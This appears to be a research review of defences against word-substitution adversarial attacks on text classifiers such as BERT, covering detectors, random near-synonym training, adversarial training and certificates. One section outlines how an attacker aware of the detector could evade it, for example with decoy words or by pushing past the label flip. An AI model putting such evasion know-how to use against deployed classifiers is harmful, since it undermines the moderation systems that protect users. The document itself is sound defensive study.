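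A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem. If 10 of every 1,000 incoming texts are altered, the detector will catch nearly all 10 but also flag 99 unaltered texts, so about nine in ten of its alarms will be false. A service could use it to choose texts for a closer check, but not to block them automatically. The detector is faster than one that deletes each word in turn, processing 2,444 news stories in 35 seconds rather than 384.

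Text length may also matter. Median text length in these datasets ranged from 44 to 161 words, so masking five tokens left most of a typical text intact. In a ten-word review, masking five tokens would remove about half the text, probably including the words that express the opinion. The detector also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, and the one tested handles English.

*RTD-Guard* claims that its detector can handle insertions because it does well on BAE, but TextAttack's version of BAE only replaces words. CLARE would be a better test. When CLARE merges "cybersecurity chief" into "chief", the remaining words are all original, so the detector has no replaced token to mask. Researchers could run this test with the detector benchmark from *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023), which includes CLARE.

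### An attacker who knows about the detector

The attacker in these tests can query the classifier but does not try to avoid the detector. ELECTRA is public, so a better-informed attacker could run it and reject replacements that look suspicious. The attacker could also add five strange but harmless words for the detector to mask, leaving the damaging replacements in place. The strange words might make a reader suspicious, but someone posting abuse may not care. Or the attacker could keep replacing words after the label flips, until the classifier is so confident in the wrong label that masking five words can't restore the correct one.

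*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports a test on AG News with a convolutional network, in which the attacker could attack the detector as well as the classifier. The word-frequency detector then gave little protection, probably because the attacker could choose common words. The paper's own method, which substitutes words at random and takes a vote, remained effective, probably because the random changes make it hard for the attacker to tell which replacements are helping.

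### Training and averaging with random near-synonyms

Hauser and colleagues' two-part defence also uses random substitutions, but it corrects the classifier's answer without first deciding whether a text has been altered.

One defense uses gradients during training to find the 40% of words that matter most in each text, leaving out function words. It replaces each of these with a near-synonym, a word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original's, and adds the new text to the training data with its original label. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to one minus its similarity, which favors looser matches because attacks also tend to use them. For example, if the two options have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the looser one is chosen four times out of five.

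When the finished classifier receives a text, the program makes eight copies and replaces a random 40% of the words in each, again leaving function words unchanged. It adds up the classifier's scores for the eight copies and picks the label with the highest total. An attack depends on a particular combination of words, and the random changes often disrupt that combination.

The table shows attack success rates. Hauser and colleagues had already restricted BERT-Attack and PWWS to near-synonyms, which removed many of their successes.

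| | AG News: no defence | AG News: training | AG News: training and averaging | Yelp: no defence | Yelp: training | Yelp: training and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 52.37% | 3.93% | 90.47% | 29.79% | 4.37% |
| PWWS, restricted | 16.38% | 10.73% | 2.55% | 33.26% | 10.52% | 2.54% |
| BERT-Attack, restricted | 20.72% | 18.61% | 3.73% | 49.53% | 16.49% | 4.86% |
| Accuracy on untouched texts | 94.57% | 94.82% | 93.84% | 97.31% | 97.10% | 96.59% |

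The full defence lowers accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on each dataset, or seven extra mistakes per thousand untouched texts. It also requires eight classifications per text, and the answer can vary between runs. The training is necessary to keep the loss of accuracy small, because averaging without it reduced accuracy on AG News to 87.89%.

On Yelp, training provides most of the protection against BERT-Attack. On AG News, nearly all of it comes from averaging, which was tested less thoroughly. Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks against the trained classifier alone and applied the averaging afterwards. They did not let an attacker query the whole system, though they expect it would remain hard to fool. The experiment with random substitution and voting gives this some support, but it used a different defence and classifier.

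The defence also draws on the same near-synonyms as the restricted attacks, so the 3.73% and 4.86% figures are not estimates for the original BERT-Attack, which can use other words.

### Training on the attack's own output

Adversarial training is a more direct method. It involves running the attack on the training data and adding the altered texts, with their original labels, to the training set. Li and colleagues tried this on MNLI in the BERT-Attack paper. Accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on untouched pairs fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack still succeeded on about 73% of the pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly, down from 91%.

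The CLARE paper reports a similar gain on AG News. CLARE's success rate against BERT fell from 79.1% to 61.1%, and the share of words it had to change rose from 6.1% to 11.2%. Accuracy on unaltered stories fell by only 0.2 points. A convolutional network trained on a tenth of the data gained much less, and the success rate against it fell from 99.0% to 95.5%.

Hauser and colleagues compared their random replacements with two kinds of adversarial training. For the simpler kind, they trained on 179,335 TextFooler texts generated from the Yelp training data, but TextFooler's success rate rose from 90.47% to 95.12%. The other kind generated new attacks throughout training. On AG News, it took 160 hours and reduced the restricted BERT-Attack's success rate to 9.38%. Random replacement took five and a half hours but reduced the rate only to 18.61% before averaging. On Yelp, random replacement did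 better, although Hauser and colleagues had stopped the adversarial training early to save time.

### When the stored label is wrong

Adversarial training assumes that the original label is still correct after words are replaced. Suppose an entailment pair has the premise "The shop is open on Sunday" and the hypothesis "Customers can visit on Sunday." BERT-Attack could change "open" to "closed", because it removes antonyms only for sentiment tasks. The correct label would then be contradiction, but the pair would still be labeled entailment in the training data. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to ignore the word that determines the label.

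The usual training loss makes the classifier's probabilities match the labels in the data. If the training data contains a honest texts with a certain wording, all labelled negative, and b altered texts with the same wording, all labelled positive, the loss for these texts is

$$-a\log(1-p) - b\log p$$

where p is the probability of the positive label. The loss is smallest when p = b/(a + b). With 60 honest complaints and 40 mislabelled ones, the classifier learns to call the wording positive with a probability of 0.4. With 90 mislabelled ones, the probability is 0.6, and the classifier will now get the honest complaints wrong.

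The usual measure, after-attack accuracy, can hide this damage because it also treats the original label as correct. A classifier that has learned to ignore "closed" will score higher on altered pairs of this kind. Some of the rise from 7.9% to 23.1% on MNLI may therefore reflect learned mistakes. The judges in the BERT-Attack paper often disagreed with the stored label of an altered pair, so wrong labels were probably common. But the small loss of accuracy on untouched pairs suggests that the damage to ordinary text was limited.

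Training on news stories altered by CLARE is less of a concern, because people agreed with the labels of the altered stories almost as often as with those of the originals. Training on film reviews altered by CLARE could be much more harmful, because readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the original label to barely more than half of them.

Human screening would remove many of the wrong labels, but it is expensive at this scale. TextFooler produced 103,026 altered texts from the AG News training data, and judging each one five times, as in AdvGLUE, would take more than half a million judgements. Random near-synonyms can also change the correct label, especially when they replace 40% of the words. They are probably less likely to reverse it, because counter-fitting keeps most antonyms out of the candidate set and the program doesn't search for words that change the classifier's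 answer.

### What a certificate covers

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a successful attack that nobody has tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no text in a specified set will change the classifier's answer. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) defines this set by allowing each word to stay the same or become one of its eight nearest neighbours in GloVe, provided the neighbour lies within a distance of 0.5. A ten-word text can have up to 9<sup>10</sup> versions, or about 3.5 billion, so checking them individually is impractical.

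The method instead limits how far the network's output can move. If δ is the change in the input vectors, F<sup>i</sup> one of the outputs, M a bound on the slopes and T a bound on how fast the slopes change, then

$$|F^i(x+\delta) - F^i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

If a model has a single input, a slope bound of 2 and a curvature bound of 4, changing the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. If two labels' scores differ by 0.5 and each can move by at most 0.22, the gap can shrink by at most 0.44, so their order can't change. Training penalises large values of the two bounds, M and T, to keep these movements small.

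The curvature term does not tighten this guarantee. If M already bounds the slope everywhere between the two inputs, the first sum is enough, and the second only loosens the bound. Penalising curvature may still help the network learn, but that needs experimental evidence.

The paper's "certified" accuracy figures also come from tests against three attacks (PWWS, a genetic attack and a particle-swarm attack), and are not the share of texts with a proven guarantee. On Yahoo questions, a convolutional network kept its correct answer on 90.7% of texts under the particle-swarm attack, compared with 67.3% for the previous method. But its accuracy on untouched questions was 63.3%, down from 72.6% with ordinary training.

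Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so the 90.7% corresponds to about 57% of all questions. The previous method's 67.3% may be a share of all questions. The rival defences' accuracy under attack is always lower than their accuracy on untouched texts, while S-GBT's is higher in 10 of 12 tests. If so, the previous method labelled more questions correctly under attack.

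None of the three attacks uses a masked language model, and most of BERT's suggestions would fall outside the certified set. BAE considers 50 candidates at each position, and at most eight of them can be permitted neighbours. BAE had almost no successes under Hauser and colleagues' looser near-synonym rule, which suggests that the actual overlap is small. The certificate covers only texts of the same length, so it excludes CLARE's insertions and merges. Bouri and colleagues derive their bounds only for convolutional and recurrent networks, not for BERT.

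Enlarging the set to include everything BERT suggests could admit replacements that reverse a text's meaning. If the set for "the food was good" included "the food was bad", a certificate would guarantee that the classifier gives both reviews the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. A set built from ordinary GloVe neighbours already carries some of this risk, because those neighbours can include opposites.
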